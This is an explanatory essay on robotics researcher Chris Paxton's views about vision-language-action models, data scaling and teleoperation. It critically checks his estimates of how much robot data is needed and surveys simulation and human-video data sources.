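# Chris Paxton on data scaling, teleoperation and robot foundation models

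## Who Chris Paxton is and how he judges the first vision-language-action models

Chris Paxton is a robotics researcher who writes the newsletter *It Can Think!* and co-hosts the podcast *RoboPapers* with Michael Cho. He often writes about robot foundation models, which are large models that engineers train on many tasks, and often on many robots, and then adapt to new tasks or robots. Paxton thinks data will eventually "solve" robotics, but that the first of these models fell short and that people cannot record enough data just by steering robots by hand.

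Paxton came to the subject from task planning, a different approach in which software works out a sequence of steps for the robot to follow. It was the topic of his doctorate at Johns Hopkins University, which he finished in 2018. He then spent four years at NVIDIA and two at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research arm, before leading embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) at Hello Robot. His personal website still lists that job as his current one, but he has since moved to AI work at Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots. The company gains if customers believe that general skills will come with more data, which is a reason for caution when he is optimistic on that point. He still publishes, and in *Some notes on robot evaluations* (4 December 2026) he linked to a new essay on how better models are changing the way researchers test robots.

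### Why robots lack an equivalent of web text

Language models learn from text that people wrote for other purposes and put on the web. Training a robot requires records that pair each camera image with the movement command that followed it, and almost nobody produces those by accident. Researchers usually make them by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot directly while a computer stores its sensor readings and movements. Each recorded performance of a task is called a demonstration, and training a robot to reproduce the actions in demonstrations is called imitation learning.

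As a result, robot datasets lack both volume and variety. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) judged even the largest to be a fraction of the size of benchmark datasets in computer vision, which had 5 to 18 million items, and in language, which had 1.5 to 4.5 billion. Many robot datasets also covered a single room, a single set of objects or a narrow range of tasks. In *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated that a current vision-language model is trained on something like 100,000 years of data.

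### How a vision-language-action model works

Even if robot data could not match the web any time soon, a robot might still use what another model had learned from the web. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) built Google's RT-2 on this idea and called this type of model a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

A VLA runs in a loop. The robot's cameras supply one or more images, and a user gives an instruction such as "pick up the can". An image encoder converts the images into the same kind of vectors the model uses for words, so that one network can process both together. That network is a vision-language model, already trained on web images and text to caption pictures and answer questions about them. An action component turns the network's output into a movement or a short run of movements. The robot carries these out, and the loop starts again with new images.

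RT-2 had no separate action component. Brohan and colleagues represented each action as text, using eight numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation, one for how far the gripper should extend, and one to signal the end of the task. They divided the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal bins and assigned each bin a token, the unit of text that a language model processes. Training then resembled ordinary question answering, where the question was what action the robot should take to follow the instruction and the correct answer was a string of numbers. They also kept the original web data in the training mix, because models that they fine-tuned on robot data alone generalised less well.

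The robot data came from 13 robots that Google's staff ran for 17 months in an office kitchen, and the rest came from the web. In the best-known trial, the robot was told to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift and pushed it to her photograph, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. But RT-2 was slow. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), produced one to three actions a second, and a version with 5 billion produced about five. A robot ideally gets fresh instructions about 50 times a second, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and RT-2's slowness made its motion jerky and erratic.

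Five members of the RT-2 team left to co-found the start-up Physical Intelligence. Unlike RT-2, the company's first large model, *π0* (2024), generates a whole chunk of future movements as continuous values. It does this by adding an "action expert", a component trained with flow matching, to a pretrained vision-language model. In standard flow matching, training blends a demonstrated chunk of actions A with a chunk of random noise ε as τA + (1 − τ)ε, where τ is between 0 and 1. Given the blend, the images and the instruction, the network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the real actions. At run time, the expert starts with pure noise (τ = 0) and moves along the predicted direction in small steps until τ reaches 1 and the noise has become a usable chunk of movements.

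Physical Intelligence's models generate up to 50 actions at once this way, enough for one second of motion at 50 actions a second, so the robot does not have to wait for the network between actions. Flow matching also handles tasks that people perform in more than one way. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that averages their movements will drive the arm into the cup, whereas flow matching produces one route or the other.

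The Taylor Swift trial makes the contribution of borrowed web knowledge look clearer than it is. On an episode of Paxton and Cho's *RoboPapers*, the guests Jianke Zhang and Yanjiang Guo described how they converted many vision-language models into VLAs with the same minimal recipe and compared them on three benchmarks. Starting from a pretrained model always helped, but a model's general competence was a poor guide to how well it would control a robot. The bottleneck was the part that processes images, not the part that handles language.

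### Open X-Embodiment and the models trained on it

RT-2's robot data came from one office kitchen. In Open X-Embodiment, O'Neill and colleagues tried to get more varied data by combining 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories. Together these held more than a million recorded runs on 22 kinds of robot, from single arms to two-armed machines and four-legged walkers. An embodiment is a robot's body, including its arms, joints, hands and cameras, and data from robots with different bodies are called cross-embodiment data.

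The team only roughly standardized the datasets for training. They picked one camera view from each and reduced every action to seven numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening. They did not align the robots' coordinate frames, and the same number could mean a position on one robot and a velocity on another, so the same output might produce very different motions. Most of the recorded skills were variants of picking up and putting down objects.

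The team trained new versions of RT-2 and its much smaller predecessor, RT-1 (35 million parameters), on data from nine robot arms and called them RT-X. They wanted to know whether adding other robots' data would make a policy (the trained network that chooses a robot's next action) perform better than training it only on data from its own setting. It did on several robots, an effect they called positive transfer. This could not be taken for granted, because the data matched only crudely.

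Two openly released models were soon trained on the collection. According to Codesota's *From simulation to the factory floor* (2026), Octo, from Berkeley, was trained on Open X-Embodiment and the DROID dataset, while OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute, was trained on Open X-Embodiment. A laboratory could adapt either model to its own robot with limited data, whereas laboratories had usually trained a separate model for every robot and application.

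### Paxton's verdict

Open X-Embodiment won the best paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), the largest conference in the field. A year later, in *ICRA 2025 was bigger and more serious* (2025), Paxton called it "cool and ambitious", but also the product of a field "captivated by the idea of big data solving robotics" and not yet by the reality of it. He preferred the best learning paper of 2025, which dealt with compressing and retrieving robot data.

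He is blunter in *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, an essay that appears to date from mid-2025, since it discusses a conference held that May and the release of the language model Kimi K2. He credits the boom in robot learning mainly to ALOHA and UMI, two projects that made demonstrations cheap to record. He covers the early VLAs in half a sentence, listing Open X-Embodiment, OpenVLA and Octo and adding that "those didn't really work". He calls RT-X "still clumsy, still jerky". His evidence is a video, and he gives no success rates.

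This is hard to dispute as a description of how the robots moved. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2 and now runs Physical Intelligence, has called the Coke-can trial a "pretty pathetic demonstration of what robots could do". In another trial, the gripper lurched back and forth with a strawberry for several seconds before getting it into a bowl. Brohan and colleagues wrote in their paper that the main limit was that RT-2 could put familiar movements to new uses but had no physical skills beyond those in the robot data.

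"Didn't really work" is too harsh a summary of the experiments. Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials and found large gains with unfamiliar objects and instructions. O'Neill and colleagues found that training on data from other robots helps. One policy can outperform another while both still fail often, so their result is compatible with Paxton's complaint. They offered their data collection as a start and did not promise a dependable general robot. They said the pooled data might be too small and too narrow to produce the generalisation seen in large language models.

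Paxton's account of what later models got right is only partly convincing. He names two changes. The first is an action component built on diffusion, a close relative of flow matching that also turns noise into movements. Google, NVIDIA, Xiaomi and others have indeed adopted diffusion or flow matching for their VLAs. But models also began to output many actions at once with this change, and that alone would remove much of the jerkiness. Nor was writing movements as tokens a fatal flaw. The bins were fairly fine. If a gripper could move 20 centimetres along one axis in a single step, 256 bins would place it to within a millimetre. Physical Intelligence has also gone back to tokens. In early 2025 it published a more efficient way of turning actions into tokens and released a model that used it alongside π0.

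The second change he identifies is training on mixed sources, such as web images, recordings of people doing tasks and AI-generated video. RT-2 had already trained on web images and robot data together, so only the wider range of sources was new. Physical Intelligence has since added reinforcement learning, in which robots improve by trial and error, and its robots now make espresso with smooth, confident motions. Too much changed between 2023 and 2025 to credit the improvement to one or two factors.

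### The ICRA 2025 debate and Paxton's change of mind

The essay takes its question from a debate, moderated by Goldberg, that closed the 2025 conference in Atlanta. The motion was that data will solve robotics and automation. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the exchange in *Science Robotics* that August as *Data will solve robotics and automation*, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises the speeches.

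Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for data. Rus said that physics equations work well in controlled settings but break down outside them, and that nobody can derive a task like folding laundry from first principles. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. As his team added demonstrations across several tasks, the robot began to recover from its own errors, a behavior engineers previously had to program by hand.

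Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended mathematical models. Kaelbling worried about safety, because without a model to explain why a system works, its users cannot tell when it will stop working. Billard denied that the success of data in language and vision carries over to robotics, because real-world robot data are scarce, simulations are limited and physical tasks vary endlessly. Park added that engineers already know a good deal from physics and biology about force and motion that data alone do not fully capture. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech wanted to combine models with data, and cited robots trained purely on raw data that struggled with unusual cases a physics-based model could have predicted.

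The two sides agreed more than the debate's motion suggests. Tedrake conceded that robotics will probably need both data and models, and that it is unsettled which should lead. Goldberg published an editorial alongside the debate. The title of Goldberg (2025), as given in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, states that "Good Old Fashioned Engineering" can close the gap. The speakers disagreed about whether demonstrations can ever cover enough of the physical world's variety. Tedrake's apple example is encouraging, but it comes from a few related tasks, and Billard's objection is about all the other tasks.

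Paxton answered, "Data, I think, is going to solve robotics. Eventually." He called this a "pretty dramatic shift" in his thinking, since he used to favour planning and modular methods, in which engineers build perception, planning and control as separate parts. He had good reason to favour them. At Meta he helped run a contest in which a robot had to find any named object in a home and move it somewhere else. About 60 teams entered, and as he recalls in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a model-based method that used learning only for vision won both in simulation and in a real apartment. In the same essay he attributes the continued high ranking of π0.5, the April 2025 successor to π0, against newer models to the tens of thousands of hours of high-quality robot data the company trained it on. That is a plausible guess, but leaderboards compare finished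 products, so they cannot separate the effect of the data from that of everything else the makers did.

Paxton has also only partly changed his mind. He still expects robots to run on modules, but he expects engineers to train them together and divide them according to the available data rather than a designer's plan. VLAs are already divided this way. Because image and text data are plentiful and robot data are scarce, one part learns mostly from the web and another turns its output into movement.

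Tedrake had said in the debate that applying large pretrained language models directly to robots would not be enough. Results from late 2026 cast doubt on that. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models now hold the first two places in a robot-control index, ahead of every dedicated robot architecture. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which OpenAI's Astra, a model not built specifically for robots, beat state-of-the-art VLAs at manipulation. These results favour Paxton's bet on data over hand-built structure, though much of the data came from outside robotics, and they weaken the case for a specialised action module. Playground also found that robots controlled this way are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

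## How much data a general robot model would need

Paxton estimates how much data it would take to solve robotics, assuming data will eventually solve it, in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, an essay that appears to date from 2025. He calls it a thought experiment and invites readers to quibble with his "made-up math". He is hopeful, concluding that a company with about a billion dollars to spend could collect enough within a few years.

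### Paxton's calculation

The target is 2 trillion tokens, the amount of text Meta used to train its language model Llama 2. Paxton assumes that a robot records 10 camera frames a second and that each frame counts as one token. A model turns an image into hundreds of tokens, but he expects most of them to be useless because each frame looks much like the one before.

At 10 tokens a second, 2 trillion tokens take 200 billion seconds. A year has 31,557,600 seconds, so a single robot would have to record nonstop for about 6,338 years. (Paxton gives 6,377, but the error doesn't affect his later figures.) No robot runs around the clock, and not every second is worth recording, so Paxton multiplies by ten and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years. At that total, each robot would record a little over two hours of useful data a day.

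He then divides the 70,000 years among a fleet of 1,000 robots, which brings the time down to 70 years. He divides by 10 because simulation can supply some of the data, and by 10 again because video of people can supply more, which leaves 0.7 years.

Paxton bases the fleet size on which robots exist. Factories had more than four million industrial arms in 2023, but most deployed robots repeat one task in one place and produce little useful data. He therefore turns to humanoids, of which he thought there were hundreds or a few thousand. He guesses that running 1,000 of them for a year on varied work would cost about a billion dollars, and that Figure and Tesla could afford it. He does not break down the cost. He does not mind whether a person or a program controls the robots, or whether each attempt succeeds, as long as the data are varied.

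### Testing the steps

The last two divisions are the weak part of the estimate. Paxton assumes 10 years of simulation and 10 years of human video for every year of robot data. That makes 21 years of data in total, but he divides by 100 to get 0.7 years. Dividing by 21 gives 3.3 years for the same fleet. Dividing by 100 works only if the sources multiply each other's value, so that 21 years of mixed data train a model as well as 100 years of robot data. Paxton acknowledges that he is assuming the benefits "stack", and that this may be false.

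His looser claim that the job would take "just a few years" still holds after the correction, but his billion-dollar budget may be too low, because it covered only one year of operation. The time needed also depends on how well simulation and video substitute for robot data. If a year of either is worth half a year of robot data, the fleet needs 6.4 years, and if they are worth nothing, it needs 70.

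Paxton takes his simulation ratio from *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* by Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025). Co-training means training one model on several kinds of data, in this case recordings from real and simulated robots. Paxton says the team turned 10 real demonstrations into 1,000 simulated ones, so simulation might cut the need for real data a hundredfold. He doubts that this would hold indefinitely, so he assumes a tenfold reduction.

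He has misread the set-up. For each task on a humanoid robot, Maddukuri and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations on the real machine. People also recorded 10 in simulation, and software cut these into segments and recombined them into 1,000. More importantly, the ratio describes how much simulated data the team mixed in, not how much real data the simulation replaced.

Adding simulated data still improved success rates substantially. Across six tasks on two robots, policies trained only on real data succeeded 45.3% of the time on average. Adding simulated versions of the same tasks raised this to 81.1%, and adding older simulated data made without those tasks in mind raised it to 76.8%. With both, the average was 83.2%. When the team cut the number of simulated demonstrations from 1,000 to 100 for a task that involved moving a cup, success on that task fell from 95% to 75%.

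But each of these comparisons held the real data fixed, so they don't show how many real demonstrations the simulated data could replace. That would require knowing how many real demonstrations, used alone, would have reached 83.2%. In another experiment, the team varied the real data from 40 to 400 demonstrations and found that simulation still helped at 400, but this doesn't give the replacement rate either. Real data also remained essential. On the cup task, the best mix drew 99% of its training samples from simulation, and success dropped to as little as 60% when the team raised that share further. Most of the tasks were picking things up and putting them down, and the team warns that cloth and liquids are hard to simulate.

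The factor for human video has the same flaw. Paxton bases it on the ratio of human to humanoid data in another 2025 paper, *Humanoid Policy ~ Human Policy*, which again describes the makeup of the training data.

The biggest assumptions are two earlier ones, the data target and the number of tokens each frame is worth. Nobody has shown that a robot model needs as much data as Llama 2. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, puts the training data of GPT-3 at about 300 billion tokens and that of today's largest language models at tens of trillions. Using GPT-3's total as the target would cut the corrected estimate from 3.3 years to six months, while a target of 20 trillion tokens would raise it to 33 years. If each frame were worth 100 tokens, 1,000 robots would reach the original target in 0.7 years without any simulation or video. The calculation shows which assumptions matter, but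 it cannot predict a date.

Paxton also warns that the hard part of robotics may turn out to be the physics of contact between a gripper and the things it touches, in which case a model would need far more data from real robots. A reader commented on the essay that different robots pick up the same object with different movements, so each type might need its own 2 trillion tokens. The Open X-Embodiment experiments suggest that some learning carries over between robots, but they don't show how much.

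### Goldberg's data gap

Paxton was responding to Goldberg's estimate of 100,000 years. Paxton's estimate of 70,000 years is close, but partly by luck, since it would be 6,338 years without the tenfold allowance for idle and useless time.

Paxton and Goldberg disagree more about how to close the gap. Paxton's essay quotes Andra Keay, who writes a robotics newsletter, summarizing a talk by Goldberg. Goldberg listed four ways to close it: simulation, video, teleoperation and data from robots doing real production work. He also stressed reliability and called for combining data with traditional engineering. The two work together because traditional engineering can make a robot reliable enough for a customer to pay for it, and that robot can then record data every day at little extra cost.

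Paxton has since argued that such data are worth less than people think. In *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, he points out that a robot needs a success rate of roughly 97% to 99.9% to be useful in most real jobs. The easiest way to reach that rate is to restrict the job by fixing the parts, the lighting and the position of everything. The robot then rarely encounters anything new, so its recordings do little to help with the next job. Improvement on the original job is also slow, because failures become rare as the robot gets better. Xiaomi took about four months to raise its success rate at inserting a self-tapping nut from 90.2% to 98%.

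This is a good objection to counting all factory hours as equally useful. It is weaker against Goldberg's wider case, because a robot that pays for itself can also pay for data collection elsewhere. Paxton makes an exception for homes, where new situations keep turning up and a remote operator can take over when the robot gets stuck, though he expects collecting data even there to be "excruciating".

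### Why variety matters more than volume

Paxton bases his objection on a calculation of how many situations a robot could face. Describing a wheeled robot with two arms takes 18 numbers: three for the base's position and heading, one for torso height, six for the position and rotation of each gripper, and one for how far each gripper is open. Every loose object adds six more. If each number can take only ten values, there are 10²⁴ possible arrangements with one object, 10⁴⁸ with five, and 10⁷⁸ with ten, which approaches the number of atoms in the known universe.

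The whole 2-trillion-token target would cover at most one in 500 billion of the arrangements with a single object. Most arrangements never matter in practice, as Paxton says, but volume alone cannot cover the ones that do. A model has to generalise from examples varied enough to be informative, and the thousandth recording of the same movement in the same room adds almost nothing. Paxton therefore writes in *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* that scaling laws in robotics "will require much more diverse data" than laboratories can provide. He refers there to his essay *What are the data scaling laws for imitation learning in robotics?*, which starts from the point that data and computing are expensive, so a company wants to know the payoff before it invests.

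A data scaling law is a measured, regular relation between the amount or variety of data and performance. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of Paxton's view in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Most of the work concerned two tasks. In one, the robot had to pour water from a bottle into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it had to place a computer mouse on its pad, facing forward.

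The team varied the number of objects, the number of environments, and then both together, from 1 to 32. They recorded about 120 demonstrations in each setting and trained separate policies on different fractions of them to distinguish the effect of variety from that of volume. They tested the policies only on objects or in places new to the robot. Testers scored each step of a task, and the team scaled the total so that a perfect run earned 1. To limit bias, they tested several policies together, in random order and from identical starting positions.

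Performance followed an approximate power law in the number of objects, of environments, and of environment-object pairs (a new place with a new object in it). For the mouse task, the fitted curve was

1 − score = 1.263 × N^(−0.683),

where N is the number of pairs. Every doubling of N therefore removes about 38% of the remaining shortfall. For pouring, a doubling removes about 33%. New environments were harder to master than new objects: with only eight training objects, the policies already scored above 0.8 on unfamiliar ones.

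Performance levelled off at 50 demonstrations per pair of place and object, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. Recording several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made almost no difference once there were 16. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend recording in as many places as possible, with one new object and 50 demonstrations in each. Using this recipe, four people gathered enough data in one afternoon for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. The resulting policies succeeded 87.5% and 90% of the time in new places.

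These results support Paxton's view that a new setting is more valuable than another repetition. They also show how much data the last few percent may require. The team extrapolates that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs, 37 times as many as they used. They did not test this, and each curve is based on only six points.

The study does not test variety of tasks, the kind of variety Paxton cares about most. Each policy learned one task, and the team did not study generalisation to new tasks because they thought it would require data from thousands of tasks. Tasks that need more dexterity may also require more than 50 demonstrations per setting. Lin and colleagues cite as parallel work a 2024 paper, co-written by Paxton, on robot policies that work in new environments without retraining.

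### How large the datasets are in 2026

Paxton counts an hour of recording as 36,000 tokens, which puts the target at 55.6 million hours. He says Physical Intelligence had about 10,000 hours of robot data for π0, which is 360 million tokens, or about 1/5,600 of the target.

Open robot datasets are smaller. Open X-Embodiment has about 2,000 hours, one of its organisers said in an interview for IBM Think's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. The largest open teleoperation dataset is now ABC-130K, which Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*. The dataset has 3,553 hours from an inexpensive two-armed robot, covering 195 tasks, including folding boxes and pulling credit cards out of wallets. (XDOF's download page, *ABC-130k*, lists 3,590.7 hours.) The team used an internal collection of 7,000 hours for most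 of its experiments.

The big increase in data has come from equipment that people wear or carry while they do a task themselves. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, the start-up Generalist reported 270,000 hours from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. In *GEN-1*, published in April 2026, it reported more than half a million. Xiaomi (2026) trained its Xiaomi-Robotics-1 model on 100,000 hours from hand-held grippers before adding robot data, including 7,200 hours that it recorded in real homes. The largest collection is NVIDIA's. According to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026), the company has a million hours of first-person video with head and hand tracking, and released a tenth of it in November as Human-1M.

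| Dataset | Who or what did the task | Hours | Tokens at Paxton's rate | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment (open) | Robots | 2,000 | 72 million | 1/28,000 |
| ABC-130K (open) | Robots | 3,553 | 128 million | 1/15,600 |
| π0 (company) | Robots | 10,000 | 360 million | 1/5,600 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, first stage (company) | People with grippers | 100,000 | 3.6 billion | 1/560 |
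| Human-1M (open) | People | 100,000 | 3.6 billion | 1/560 |
| GEN-1 (company) | People with wearables | 500,000 | 18 billion | 1/110 |
| NVIDIA's full collection (company) | People | 1,000,000 | 36 billion | 1/56 |

The table understates the gap because every recorded second is counted as useful. Even so, the largest collection grew a hundredfold between π0 in 2024 and NVIDIA's in late 2026, and another increase of that size would close the remaining gap, which is a factor of 56. But much of the growth came from collecting data from people instead of robots, a switch companies can make only once, and robot data have grown far less. Paxton's own mix, in which one year of data in every 21 comes from robots, would still require about 2.6 million useful hours of robot data, about 265 times what π0 used.

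A robot may need far less data than that to be useful. Generalist reports that GEN-1 averages 99% success on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones after about one hour of robot data for each, compared with 19% for models without the large first stage of training. GEN-1 reached that rate with less than 1% of the data in Paxton's target. Generalist also says that some tasks it tried fall short of that rate. A model that needs an hour of data for each new task is also less general than the "robot GPT" Paxton has in mind.

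Generalist also has a better way to set a data target than borrowing one from Llama 2. It fits a curve showing how the model's error in predicting the next action changes with more training data, then uses the curve to estimate how much more data a given level of performance requires. But researchers disagree about how well such errors indicate a robot's actual performance. Lin and colleagues found that prediction error on held-out demonstrations often did not track real-world performance. Allshire and colleagues found that it tracked performance better than their other offline measures, but they tested this on only three tasks and still would not use it to predict success rates.

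## Where the data can come from: teleoperation, simulation and human video

Paxton's calculation uses a fixed rate to convert simulation and human video into equivalent amounts of robot data, but the real rate depends on what each kind of data lacks. Teleoperation captures the exact commands a robot needs, but each hour of data takes an hour of both a robot's and a person's time. A simulator can generate years of data in hours, though its physics is only roughly right. Video of people is plentiful and varied but contains no robot commands.

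### Teleoperation and handheld tools

ALOHA and UMI, the two projects that Paxton credits with the boom in robot learning, made demonstrations cheaper in different ways. ALOHA, by Tony Zhao and colleagues, has two pairs of arms. The operator moves the leader arms by hand, and the follower arms copy their joint angles while doing the task. A computer stores the camera images together with the leaders' joint angles, so each image is paired with the movement that should follow.

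UMI (Universal Manipulation Interface), by Cheng Chi and colleagues, records demonstrations without a robot. A person does the task with a handheld gripper that has a camera on it. Software reconstructs the gripper's path, and a robot with a similar gripper learns to reproduce such paths. People can record this way in any kitchen or workshop, though a robot arm may not be able to follow every path a human arm can.

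In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, Paxton ranks both above the early VLAs and above Diffusion Policy, the imitation-learning method that popularised generating robot movements from noise. He calls Diffusion Policy "an amazing advance", but complains that it left researchers pushing a heavy $30,000 Franka arm through each movement by hand. A mobile ALOHA kit with four arms costs only slightly more than the Franka, about what a single arm cost when he was a graduate student. He concedes that the cheap arms are less repeatable, but says they can do more tasks and researchers can take them out of the laboratory.

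DROID, a large dataset recorded on Franka arms, supports his complaint. It took 50 collectors a year to record 350 hours, an average of seven hours each, according to a table in *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026). But cheap hardware would have achieved little without learning methods that could use the recordings, and Paxton himself traces the way modern VLAs predict actions to both ALOHA and Diffusion Policy. His ranking makes sense as a claim about what was scarcest at the time.

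*Phantom* (2025) notes that ALOHA still needs a robot wherever someone records, which restricts the scale and variety of the data. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues write in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that handheld grippers get in the way of natural work.

Paxton's own limit is broader: "We will run out of teleop data eventually." Taken literally, this is wrong, because people can always record more teleoperation data, unlike the fixed stock of text on the web. But each additional hour costs about as much as the last. Ma and colleagues point out that labor and hardware make up most of the cost, so the amount of data grows only in proportion to the budget and the number of robots. AgiBot World, a dataset from 100 robots, contains 2,976 hours, or about 30 hours per robot.

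### Robots that collect their own data

Paxton expects robots eventually to improve by collecting data autonomously. He cites Brad Porter, the founder of the robotics company Cobot, who wrote that its robots were starting to "learn from play", which Paxton equates with reinforcement learning. The robot attempts a task and records the attempt, a person or program judges the result, and training makes the robot more likely to repeat actions that led to success. This saves the operator's time during the attempt, but someone still has to provide the robot and, unless software or the robot can do it, put the objects back and check the outcome.

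Robots that practise produce many failed attempts, which most datasets leave out. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) argues for keeping them, because a policy trained only on expert successes gets little data on the errors it will encounter in use. A policy that simply imitated a failed attempt would learn to repeat the failure, so researchers need to label what went wrong, add a recovery, or use the recording to train something other than the policy.

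*WorldLine* (2026) takes the last approach. Its developers recorded missed grasps, slipping objects and collisions, and used them to train a simulator that generates video predicting the results of a robot's actions. They added no labels for success or failure, so the simulator had to learn what a bad grasp looks like from the recordings themselves, which it could hardly do from successful attempts alone.

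Failure data are still scarce and poorly organised. Oopsie Data, the subject of episode 114 of *RoboPapers*, tries to change this by crowdsourcing failures in robot manipulation. The RobIn Lab at the University of Texas at Austin helps lead the project and has opened it for contributions. Paxton also counts failures as useful data in his calculation, which is reasonable for learning how objects behave, but less so for learning how to finish a task.

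### Simulation

A simulator computes how a virtual robot and the objects around it move. Engineers can record demonstrations in it, as Maddukuri and colleagues did, or train thousands of virtual robots at once by reinforcement learning, as the RAI Institute describes. Mistakes don't damage any hardware, and resetting the scene takes almost no effort.

Training in simulation works very well for walking. The start-up Figure said it collected years' worth of simulated demonstrations in a few hours, and its real robot then walked without any adjustment. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, reports that the same strategy works less well for many other tasks. The RAI Institute attributes this to simulated physics, which models flexible objects and rapidly changing contacts poorly. Both are common in housework and assembly, where a robot has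 to fold cloth or push one part into another.

Paxton treats simulation as promising but not enough on its own. In his calculation, it reduces the need for robot data but does not eliminate it, and he omits it from his list of sources that VLAs can learn from.

The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder gives it a much bigger role. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026), he argued that robotics will follow the path of language models. Language models first learned by imitating text, which rewarded confident guesses because a wrong but confident answer usually looks more like the right one than an admission of ignorance does. Reinforcement learning corrected much of this by scoring whole attempts on their outcome, and it now uses most of the computing in training.

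Vedder thinks robots are still at the imitation stage and are unreliable for similar reasons. Laboratories currently rely on DAgger, in which people correct a policy's mistakes and the corrections become new training data. He thinks having people do this for every new task is unworkable. He would instead rebuild real scenes in a conventional simulator, train the policy there with reinforcement learning, and return it to the real robot. He says he is highly confident that this approach will win.

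In July 2026 World Labs acquired SceniX, whose software turns one physical task into many controllable simulated versions, according to World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026).

Vedder argues persuasively that a commercial robot must fail very rarely, and that it needs a great deal of practice to find and fix the few failures that remain. His comparison with language models is weaker, because a mathematics problem is the same inside a computer as outside it, whereas a simulated shirt only approximates a real one. Reinforcement learning can exploit errors in the approximation, producing movements that work only in the simulator. Rebuilding a real room in simulation gets the layout right, but cameras reveal much less about friction, weight and stiffness.

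Vedder and Paxton disagree less than they seem to. Vedder still wants large-scale imitation before any practice in simulation, and both expect practice to take over from human demonstrations.

### Human video

Paxton expects robot foundation models to train on recordings of people as well as web images and robot data. Vedder writes that OpenAI already pretrained GPT-6 Astra, a large general model, partly on first-person video and teleoperation recordings, and that this is why it can control robots on basic tasks without further training.

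Human video needs more conversion than a teleoperated recording. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) started with egocentric video, recorded by cameras on people's heads. Software estimated the camera's motion and the positions of 21 points on each hand. The team then expressed the wrist's motion relative to its starting position, so that turning the head would not look like moving the arm. They converted the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints, keeping each angle within its joint's limits.

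The estimates are noisy, and a camera cannot record how hard a person squeezes. Finger motion was essential. When the team trained a model on wrist motion alone, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

Zheng and colleagues pretrained a VLA on 20,854 hours of such video. They then trained it on about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data, matched so that people and robots did similar tasks in similar scenes. Finally, they trained it on up to 100 robot demonstrations of each test task. The five tasks included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The full training sequence raised the average success rate by 54% over a model without pretraining.

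In a separate comparison without the matched set, the average task score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The model's error in predicting human hand movements fell along a log-linear curve,

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D),

where L is the error and D the amount of video. The paper gives D in hours, but the formula would then produce an impossible negative error above about 3,000 hours. It makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. On that reading, every doubling of the video lowers the error by about 0.002, and the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours. The curve must therefore flatten somewhere before that. NVIDIA, whose researchers led the study, already has a million hours.

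This shows that pretraining on human video is better than no pretraining, but not that it is better than pretraining on robot data. Ma and colleagues compared the two directly, using 5,000 hours of each to pretrain the same world-action model, which predicts both how a video will continue and what the robot should do. They then trained both versions on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks and measured how well they predicted a robot's actions on 25 other tasks. The error on these unfamiliar tasks kept falling as the team added human video, from 0.0234 at 100 hours to 0.0204 at 5,000, but improvement stalled with robot data.

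The size of the advantage is less clear than the abstract suggests. The abstract presents a 24% lower error as a comparison with robot data, but the results section gives that figure for the comparison with no pretraining. The advantage is plausible because people in the videos moved more smoothly, paused less and handled a far wider range of objects. But the robot data came from several kinds of robot, so the experiment does not show how video would compare with 5,000 equally varied hours from the robot that has to do the job.

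*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) repeated the comparison and measured completed tasks on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark. In new scenes, the model succeeded 52.3% of the time after pretraining on 5,000 hours of human video, and 45.6% after pretraining on 5,000 hours of robot data. With only 1,000 hours of human video, it succeeded 48.2% of the time, still more than with the robot data. In the benchmark's harder "random" setting, it succeeded no more than 28% of the time with either source.

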